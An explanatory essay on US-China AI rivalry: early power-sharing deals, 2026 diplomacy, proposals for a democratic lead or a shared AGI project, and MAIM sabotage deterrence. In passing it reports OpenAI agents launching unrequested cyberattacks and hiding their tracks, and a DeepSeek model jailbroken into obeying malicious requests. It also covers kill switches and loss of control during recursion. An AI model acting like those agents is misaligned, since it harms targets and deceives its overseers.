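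The assumption that one side takes everything is probably the most doubtful. Suppose the race leaves the winner with 6,000 units and the loser with 4,000. At even odds, each side values the gamble at 4,899 units, so an even split adds only about 100. People who think no lead will be decisive have little reason to want a grand bargain, though they would also give up little by signing one. A government that has never thought seriously about a decisive strategic advantage won't see anything to insure against.

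The argument also applies only to countries that might win. A country with no chance values the race at 1 unit, so it would accept almost any offer, and the United States and China have no selfish reason to offer it more. Most of the world's people live in such countries. Bostrom's principle includes them, but only because it is based on ethics.

Moorhouse compares early deals to choices behind a "veil of ignorance", where people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that they would choose the rules with the highest weighted total of welfare. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls argued that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. A follower of Rawls would choose the even split whatever the odds. Moorhouse accepts that the veil is only partial for real governments, which already know much about who has the better chips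 and models.

### Unwise terms and confident leaders

Early deals could commit governments before they understand what they are giving away, which Moorhouse considers the main argument against such deals. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government that signed away its claim to space resources next year might make a similar mistake.

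A treaty can manage some of this uncertainty by specifying what happens in each outcome that negotiators can foresee. It is much harder to write terms for outcomes nobody has thought of. The planners who designed rules for nanofactories in 2006 had a fairly detailed picture of the technology, but nobody has built one.

An expiry date would limit the damage. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible. In *How to make the future better*, the philosopher William MacAskill also wants major new institutions to need periodic renewal. His example is Intelsat, the American-led body that built the first global network of communications satellites, which began under interim agreements.

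But expiry dates weaken the insurance. If one side has become much stronger by the time the agreement runs out, the new terms will reflect that. If AI improves quickly, a five-year agreement could expire just when the weaker side needs it. Moorhouse also points out that both sides might race to strengthen their positions before the renegotiation, which could collapse the original deal.

A voiding clause would cancel a deal that was clearly misconceived given what people could have known at the time. National courts already void contracts in extreme cases, such as when one was signed under duress. Moorhouse suggests that the two sides could also let a future AI model, chosen by agreement, decide whether they had made a bad deal. Someone other than the parties would need to decide. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary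 events have endangered its supreme interests, and a state that had just pulled ahead in AI could easily use a similar clause to escape its obligations.

Owen Cotton-Barratt went further in a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse's summary of the paper. He suggested that the parties might agree only on general principles and trust wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. This would avoid locking in bad details, but it would give the weaker side less to cite in a dispute.

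The other main objection is that a country confident of winning will not sign. A country with a 99 per cent chance of winning has very little risk to insure against, and would refuse to leave its rival a share of more than about 9 per cent. Moorhouse answers that the weaker side can accept a smaller share or offer payment for an early signature.

A more modest deal might work better. Suppose the two sides agree that the winner will get 9,000 units and the loser 1,000. At even odds, this raises the value of the future to each side from 100 units to 3,000. A side with a 95 per cent chance of winning would sign too, because the deal is worth 8,063 units to it and the unrestricted race is worth 6,310. It would refuse only if its chance were above about 98.5 per cent. Under Moorhouse's assumptions, a modest guarantee for the loser therefore provides much of the benefit of an even split and gives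 a confident favourite much less reason to refuse.

Even if the parties sign a deal, they may not keep it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful parties have often broken the deals they made when they were weaker. Moorhouse discusses several ways to enforce a deal and is unsure whether any would work, but is more hopeful than not.

### What transition rules could cover

No treaty can divide "units", so governments would have to decide what to write down. Five subjects seem the most important:

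- Shares of the gains. The leader could promise other countries access to its best AI systems, part of the income from them, or part of any resources that nobody owns yet. The Outer Space Treaty did something related in 1967 by ruling out national claims to the Moon before anyone had landed there.
- Guarantees of sovereignty. Whoever leads would promise not to use the lead to disarm other states, replace their governments or take their territory. A government that mainly fears being at a rival's mercy may care about this more than about income.
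- Pace. States could limit how much computing power developers use to train a system, or how far AI takes over the work of improving AI. Powell's model suggests that a slower power shift would be less likely to cause a war.
- Transparency. States could give notice of large training runs, share the results of safety tests, report serious accidents and admit inspectors.
- A promise not to attack projects. Each state would undertake not to bomb, sabotage or hack the other's AI development.

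These rules depend on one another. A promise not to attack mostly helps the country that is ahead, since its rival gives up perhaps the only means of stopping it. The rival would want something in return, such as a guarantee of sovereignty and a share of the gains. It would also need enough transparency to know that the leader was keeping to the agreed pace. On its own, a promise not to attack could leave the rival worse off.

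People who replied to Moorhouse's summary disagreed about what a deal should do. Michael Dickens argued that if the two countries are willing to cooperate on superintelligence at all, they should agree not to build it until there is broad agreement on how to do so safely. A commenter called OscarD wanted them to build a superintelligence together, with each having some influence over its values. OscarD worried that Moorhouse, who sees advantages in having more than one system, had underestimated the threats and wars that could arise in a world divided between two. A joint system could also enforce the agreement.

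### What governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks about AI in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks were a way of "setting up the table" and produced no major agreement. That November, President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI.

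Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. They settled little else about AI. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu compared their accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by it. Washington presented a set of practical deals, and Beijing a doctrine for the relationship.

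When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. But the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

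Even the name of the technology is confusing. The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, so in American statements that term can now mean any AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same agreement but still called the technology artificial intelligence.

A communication channel between governments could still be useful. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, worry that one government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation by the other. A quick explanation might prevent such a crisis, but it would do much less to stop a preventive war, which doesn't depend on a misunderstanding.

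Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from an existing arrangement under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that talks between the two governments can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more cautious. It warns that support from the leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up on decisions.

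Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. In February, both countries had declined to join an international declaration on the responsible military use of AI, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military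 AI Responsibility Declaration* reported.

The competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne also quotes Bessent as saying that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their technological lead.

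### China's own proposals

China has proposed a much broader set of rules, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. Under the initiative, states should respect each other's sovereignty and not use AI to interfere in each other's internal affairs. It also calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI under human control, and discussing an international governing body at the United Nations.

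In July 2025, at an annual conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. The plan includes shared infrastructure, open-source software, safety, and help for developing countries. Asia Times reports that at the July 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South.

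These proposals include some of what the insurance argument recommends, but they are also convenient for China. Equal access and an end to exclusive groups would undermine American chip controls, and respect for sovereignty would protect the Chinese government from outside criticism. The proposals don't commit China to giving up any specific share of what it might gain if it won.

The two governments seem to want different things from their dialogue. 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese state-run economic news site, expresses hope that the dialogue will help to build global rules and better systems for assessing risk. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This roughly fits Moorhouse's model, in which the side that is behind is more eager to sign early. But it is weak evidence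 for the model, because Trump has other objections to AI rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

| Possible rule | US–China talks in 2026 | China's own proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the gains | Nothing announced | Equal rights to AI and help for developing countries, with no fixed shares |
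| Guarantees of sovereignty | Nothing specific to AI | A general principle of respect for sovereignty |
| Pace | No agreed limit | No agreed limit |
| Transparency | A channel for incidents, not yet defined | Risk testing and exchange of information |
| Promise not to attack projects | Nothing announced | No specific promise |

The military agreement, as Bessent describes it, fits none of these rows. Keeping people involved in military decisions could make an accidental war less likely, but it would not limit a lead or protect the country that fell behind. The chip controls affect the pace of Chinese development, but the United States imposed them alone.

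Diplomats usually start with easier subjects and leave the hardest for later. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends this order for AI, starting with a short list of technical risks and considering red lines or limits on releasing models only after the two sides have gradually rebuilt some trust. The insurance argument is a reason to start with the hardest questions, about shares and sovereignty, because agreement on them becomes less likely as a winner emerges. The gradual approach would lose little if a lead took decades to open, but if one could open within a year or two, the two governments might still be discussing what counts as an incident when one of them pulled ahead. They could reduce that risk by negotiating a modest guarantee for the loser alongside the technical talks.

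## The view that one country or coalition should lead and set the terms

Some people accept that the transition needs rules but doubt that rivals can write them together in time. They want the United States, or a group of democracies, to get well ahead and then offer terms to everyone else.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued for this view in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence by about 2030 and thought the US government would have to take charge of developing it. That October, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply and keep chips from its opponents. The two men's reasoning was otherwise much the same.

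### The case for a lead

AI is so valuable that companies and governments will probably keep developing it, and no authority can make all of them stop. If one country holds back, another will go ahead. On this view, some country or coalition is going to lead, so the important question is which one.

A democracy looks like the safer leader because AI could remove one of the oldest limits on tyranny, a dictator's need for police, soldiers and officials who are willing to obey. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's paper on competition with China, argues that AI could replace these people and allow repression on a far larger scale. Elected leaders have to answer to voters and courts, but Amodei doesn't think this is enough protection. In an essay quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, he warned that the tools democracies need against autocracies could be "turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries".

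A wide lead also gives a country time to fix safety problems. If it is eighteen months ahead, it can stop for a year and still be six months ahead. With a lead of two months, it can hardly stop at all. But the leading company in that country may have a much smaller lead over its domestic rivals. The best American company might be eighteen months ahead of its Chinese rivals and only a few weeks ahead of the next American one, which would leave it little freedom to stop. A national lead therefore allows for caution only if a law or an agreement also restrains competition at home.

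The last part of the case is that rivals settle when they can't catch up. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits. Amodei expected the coalition to keep attracting countries until its opponents were better off joining than competing. Fearon's model supports part of this argument, but only once the lead has stopped changing.

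### What Anthropic and the US government want in 2026

Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead in AI by 2028. It calls for tighter controls on chip exports, action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and more sales of American AI abroad. It expects safety talks with China to go best when the American advantage is large. It fears that if the two countries are level, companies will release models without enough testing and governments will be reluctant to regulate them. The measures it proposes would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so it has a commercial interest in them.

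The paper also offers some evidence that American developers are more careful. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is a real difference in safety practice, but it is weak evidence about whether a democratic government would use a decisive lead well.

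Amodei described the coalition more fully in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

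Amodei has since changed his mind about slowing AI development. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei thought a slowdown was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. In September he called on companies to slow down voluntarily, because developers were increasingly using AI to design the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and then hidden their tracks.

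Even so, he wrote on 6 December that American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of that "very low" but thought it worth trying, since a pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two. He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China through export and security controls while the Chinese Communist Party limited its own AI because it felt threatened by the technology.

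The US government shares the aim of staying ahead but has shown much less interest in the rest. In September, Trump brushed aside the calls to slow down and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is meant to make allies customers for American chips and models, but it doesn't offer them a vote on what American companies build.

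### A shared project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan, with a draft treaty, for a group of governments to build AGI together and then go on to superintelligence. Its author describes it as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The author assumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder.

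Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work, and it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner. The author accepts that drawback because a developer with no close competitor could stop and start development as safety required.

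Members vote in proportion to their shares. The United States gets 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders get 15 per cent between them. Countries and companies that join later can buy 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent is for countries that keep the rules. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States would decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and how to limit its aims so that it isn't loyal to any one country or person, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. They would therefore need the support of both the United States and other members.

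The voting rule has a gap, though, because companies can buy shares but can't vote. If they bought 22 of the 23 per cent on sale, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 78 votes, exactly two thirds. The only remaining check on the United States would be the requirement that the founders agree, which the draft treaty leaves out.

The plan adds physical checks in case the United States tries to take over. The project would encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could use to run a copy) and divide them among the nine founders. Six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. These checks might fail in a crisis, because a model can't run unless its weights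 are usable somewhere, and half of the data centres would be on American soil.

### Intelsat as a precedent

The plan borrows heavily from Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose interim agreements MacAskill also admires. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a network alone, but officials preferred an international one because they wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

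In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the public held the rest, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed Intelsat's satellite system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

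Each member's votes depended on how much it would use the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long calls within a country, including those between the American mainland and Hawaii, which raised the American share. The United States began with just over 60 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that it would never have less than 50.5 per cent. Important decisions required another 12.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. If members deadlocked for sixty days over a budget, contract or launch, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

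The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they couldn't build a rival system and partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. It kept the promise, and the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the American share to 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's management by 1979.

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat but stayed out. Most of its long-distance calls were domestic, so it had less need of an international network and would have had few votes in one that allocated votes by international traffic. It already had its own satellites, and its officials objected to an American company managing the system. In 1968 they proposed an alternative, Intersputnik, in which every member would have one vote. Nine communist countries founded it in 1971, and it remained small.

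### Whether China would accept the terms

The three proposals would ask different things of a country left outside.

| Proposal | What a rival would have to do | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence | Non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits |
| Amodei, 2026 | Meet the coalition's standards, including an end to AI-powered repression | Chips, trade and shared defence |
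| Forethought, 2026 | Stop training frontier models without permission, and not attack members | Access to models, trade in AI products, a promise to respect its sovereignty, and a share of the profits |

Amodei's terms are the hardest for Beijing, because the Chinese government would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power. Forethought's terms don't require China to change how it is governed, but countries that refuse them would lose all AI-related trade.

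China would get only about 0.9 per cent of the profits if every country qualified, because half of the 10 per cent set aside for countries that keep the rules would be divided equally and half by population. In Moorhouse's example, where the winner takes 10,000 units, that is about 90 units. With logarithmic utility, China should take the 90 units and give up the race if it thinks its chance of winning is below about 49 per cent. With the milder risk aversion that Moorhouse also considers, the threshold is about 9 per cent. China could get more by joining and buying shares. So the small offer might not prevent a deal, provided the Chinese government is very averse to risk and believes it would receive the money.

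China would have good reason to doubt that the project would keep its promises. It would have to stop training its best models, and inspectors would check that it had. In return, it would receive promises from a project in which the United States makes most of the decisions. The founders would hold all the kill switches and pieces of the weights, so China could not stop the project if the founders agreed to break those promises.

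The timing of the offer is another difficulty. Aschenbrenner wanted to make it once China knew it could not win, but in Powell's model a declining state attacks earlier, while it still has a good chance of winning. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A government that believed this would want to act long before the gap was that wide. There may also never be a clear moment of defeat. Anthropic cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and without one China could keep hoping to catch up.

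Intelsat is a poor guide here. The Soviet Union could refuse to join with little harm to itself, because American telephone satellites did not threaten its survival.

### Whether the leader would share power later

Intelsat is better evidence on this question, since the United States did give up its majority. But American negotiators had always expected their technological lead to shrink. They sought as much control as possible in the early years, when the important choices about satellite design had to be made, and in exchange gave up later influence that they thought they would lose anyway.

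With AI, American dominance could instead grow, and Forethought notes that this may make the United States less willing to make this trade. Under the draft treaty, the permanent terms are due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The founders might therefore negotiate them when the American advantage is greatest, and the United States could block any change it dislikes.

The allies have more to bargain with than they had in the 1960s, because the United States can't yet make the best chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. That advantage will fade if the United States builds its own industry or buys enough chips. Allies who want a permanent limit on American votes would do better to ask for it at the start.

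### What other countries would gain

Europe shows how hard it is to bargain when trailing in AI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, found that Europe hosted only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies' models were six to twelve months behind the best. They warn that the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. They also think Europe's main sources of leverage give it only limited influence.

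Forethought is more hopeful about leverage. It suggests that allies could form a group before approaching Washington, then threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets, or start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that competes with Boeing. The last threat isn't very convincing from countries with so little computing power. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, so withholding them would hurt the United States, but ASML relies on American parts and the United States could retaliate. Acting as a group would probably still help. The Europeans negotiated together over Intelsat and won the promise of new terms.

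Under the project, the Netherlands and Germany would still depend on the United States, but they would have a vote, a share of the profits and access to frontier chips. The eight smaller founders would own less than 2 per cent each on average, so their power would come mostly from the rule that six founders must agree. France is not a founder and, like other European Union countries outside the group, would have to buy its way in later.

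Poorer countries would gain less, though more than they would from a purely American project. India would get about 0.9 per cent without paying for it, and a small country a few hundredths of a per cent. Even this could be a great deal of money if AGI made the world many times richer, but it would give these countries little say over how the project was run. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, makes this complaint about Amodei's coalition, which treats developing countries only as recipients of benefits. Many of them have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, so they are among the most exposed if someone uses AI to make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Ryan wants them to help set the standards for testing, and thinks they are unlikely to cooperate with rules that others wrote for them.

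### Whether a better deal is available

Critics think that pursuing a lead creates the danger it is supposed to prevent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself in response. Chip controls are an example. Amodei presents them as a way to keep democracies safe, but when he combined them with his call to slow down, China's state-backed Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times reported. The bargaining model points to a related danger. A coalition that tries to extend its lead from a few months to two years is trying to make the power shift larger, and a very large training programme would also make it faster.

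Ryan's objection is more practical. A dangerous model could do harm far outside the coalition, and inspectors need to look where the dangerous work is happening, including in countries the coalition doesn't trust. The safeguards on nuclear materials that developed around the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered rivals as well as friends.

Supporters of a lead can reply that nobody is offering a better deal. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China. When reporters asked about Amodei's idea of a global pause in December, China's foreign ministry called for "genuine multilateralism" and a framework based on broad consensus, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), but did not offer to pause. Democracies that waited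 for such an agreement could lose their advantage and get nothing in return.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the United States to stop and hope that China follows, but a weaker one to proposals for more modest agreements. Washington and Beijing agreed to open their channel for AI incidents while the United States was still restricting chip sales, so competition doesn't rule out every deal. Larger deals look impossible partly because the American administration has said that it doesn't want talks with China to lead to global governance. The supporters' own plan also depends on a deal with Beijing, which has given no sign that it would accept terms from a victorious coalition.

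The two approaches are easier to combine than either side tends to suggest. If a coalition intends to offer China non-interference and a share of the gains after winning, it could make the same offer now and keep competing. It would give up little by offering early, and China could still ask for something to back up the promise, such as inspectors in the data centres or a kill switch of its own.

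## The view that rivals should hold each other in check

A kill switch would let China stop an American project that broke its promises. Some writers think China already has something close to a kill switch, because it could sabotage the project, and that the United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They hope this will discourage each country from trying to dominate the other. Other writers think threats of sabotage are more likely to cause a war than prevent one. They would rather make each country so resilient that a rival's lead could do it little harm. Governments could start on either idea without a treaty.

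### The threat to sabotage a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would respond to a rival's attempt to build superintelligence by threatening to disable the project, first through covert interference or cyberattack and in the extreme case through physical attack. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is the main part of a wider strategy that also includes limiting the spread of advanced chips and staying competitive in AI.

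*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the clearest account of what should trigger sabotage. It proposes drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. Recursion might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. People would also be supervising least at that point, so the developer might lose control of the result. Either outcome would give a rival reason to intervene, and even the developer's allies would have reason to worry.

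MAIM is a forecast as well as a proposal. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats it mainly as a prediction that countries will use force to keep rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they could, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so the threat would exist even if no government adopted MAIM as a policy. The proposals are meant to make the use of that threat more orderly. Governments would start with mild sabotage and escalate by steps, tie their threats to particular dangers, and keep discussing where the red lines are.

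In the bargaining model, sabotage might keep the peace by lowering the chance that a rival's project works. In the four-year example, the state about to fall behind had reason to attack only if it thought that chance was more than about 42 per cent. Suppose the payments are the same as before and the project is certain to work if left alone. A state that expects its sabotage to succeed at least 58 per cent of the time then has no reason to go to war, provided the sabotage takes few resources and doesn't start a war itself.

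But if the rival protects its project well, sabotage stops working and war becomes attractive again. Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' work. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

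### Seeing the line and acting on it

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, published objections the same month. Mazarr restated them in February 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One objection is that there is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack triggers retaliation.

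Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the country's power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while people outside an AI company may not know when its systems have taken over the research. Companies are also approaching that line gradually, as Amodei warned in September, so there may be no single moment for a spy to report.

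AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to watch than the MAIM proposal assumes. Even good intelligence could often mislead. Suppose a rival starts a recursion in one year out of twenty, and a spy agency detects nine out of ten recursions but raises a false alarm in one out of ten ordinary years. Over a thousand years there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

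David Abecassis, another critic, adds that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but more harmless projects would cross it.

A government sure of the danger might still be unable to do much about it. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaying the leading project could be enough, but a country with many data centres could move the work. Mueller discusses the choice of attack in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A large missile attack on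 American data centres could not be anonymous, and the attacker would have to fear a devastating response. An attack small enough to hide might escape punishment but would probably do less damage.

The RAND critics also doubt that the threat would make anyone stop. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a state would gain ten times as much by winning as it would lose from any further damage that sabotage did. It will then keep racing unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than ten times out of eleven. With these invented numbers, sabotage that worked seven times in ten would be reliable enough to spare one side a war but would not make the other side stop, so the two countries would go on racing and sabotaging each other.

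Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar result with a formal model in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though both sides would do better by cooperating. When Root adds shared dangers to the model, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation to limit the spread of the technology becomes more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would keep racing no matter what if it expected its rivals to respond forcefully. Even if one did, they argue, MAIM would slow it down by forcing it to spend heavily on protection. If it also refused to negotiate or let anyone see what it was doing, other governments would learn something about its intentions.

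The RAND critics worried most about how each side would behave while waiting for the other to cross the line. Each would study the other's AI programme with near-paranoia, and a misreading could lead to an attack. They called this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is partly right. A frightened government will consider sabotage whether or not it has a doctrine, and a clear warning is less likely to cause a misunderstanding than a surprise attack. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage any recursion will look weak if it does nothing, so it may act on evidence it would otherwise have thought insufficient. Its rival then has more reason to hide its work, which leaves even less evidence to go on.

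### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. MAD depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces, such as missiles on submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal of 400 warheads, the victim would still have 20, enough to devastate the attacker's largest cities. So neither side gains by striking first, and neither has to act quickly on a warning that may be false, because it can still retaliate if it waits.

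Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts this logic. Nuclear peace held because neither superpower could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM rests on a standing threat to strike first. Mazarr acknowledges that both superpowers considered weapons and plans for a first strike, but thinks their leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM and MAD work differently. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and consider it unhelpful to judge it by the conditions for MAD. MAIM doesn't need guaranteed retaliation, because a state acts before its rival's project succeeds. It can also work if nobody finds out who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage can still discourage a project. They also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades. MAIM has to hold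 off superintelligence only for some years, until governments can set up a more stable, verifiable system.

This answers the objection that the analogy is poor, but it also removes the best reason to expect MAIM to be stable. A government can safely wait under MAD but may not be able to under MAIM because, as Mazarr points out, a rival that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. That brings back the problem of the two gunslingers, where each side does better by acting first.

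| | MAD | MAIM | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After an attack | Before a rival's project succeeds | After an attack |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Both countries' populations | Both countries' AI projects | As little as possible |
| What has to survive | Forces for retaliation | The means of sabotage | AI projects, essential services and the means to retaliate |
| Cost of waiting for better information | Low | Possibly very high | Low if the preparations work |

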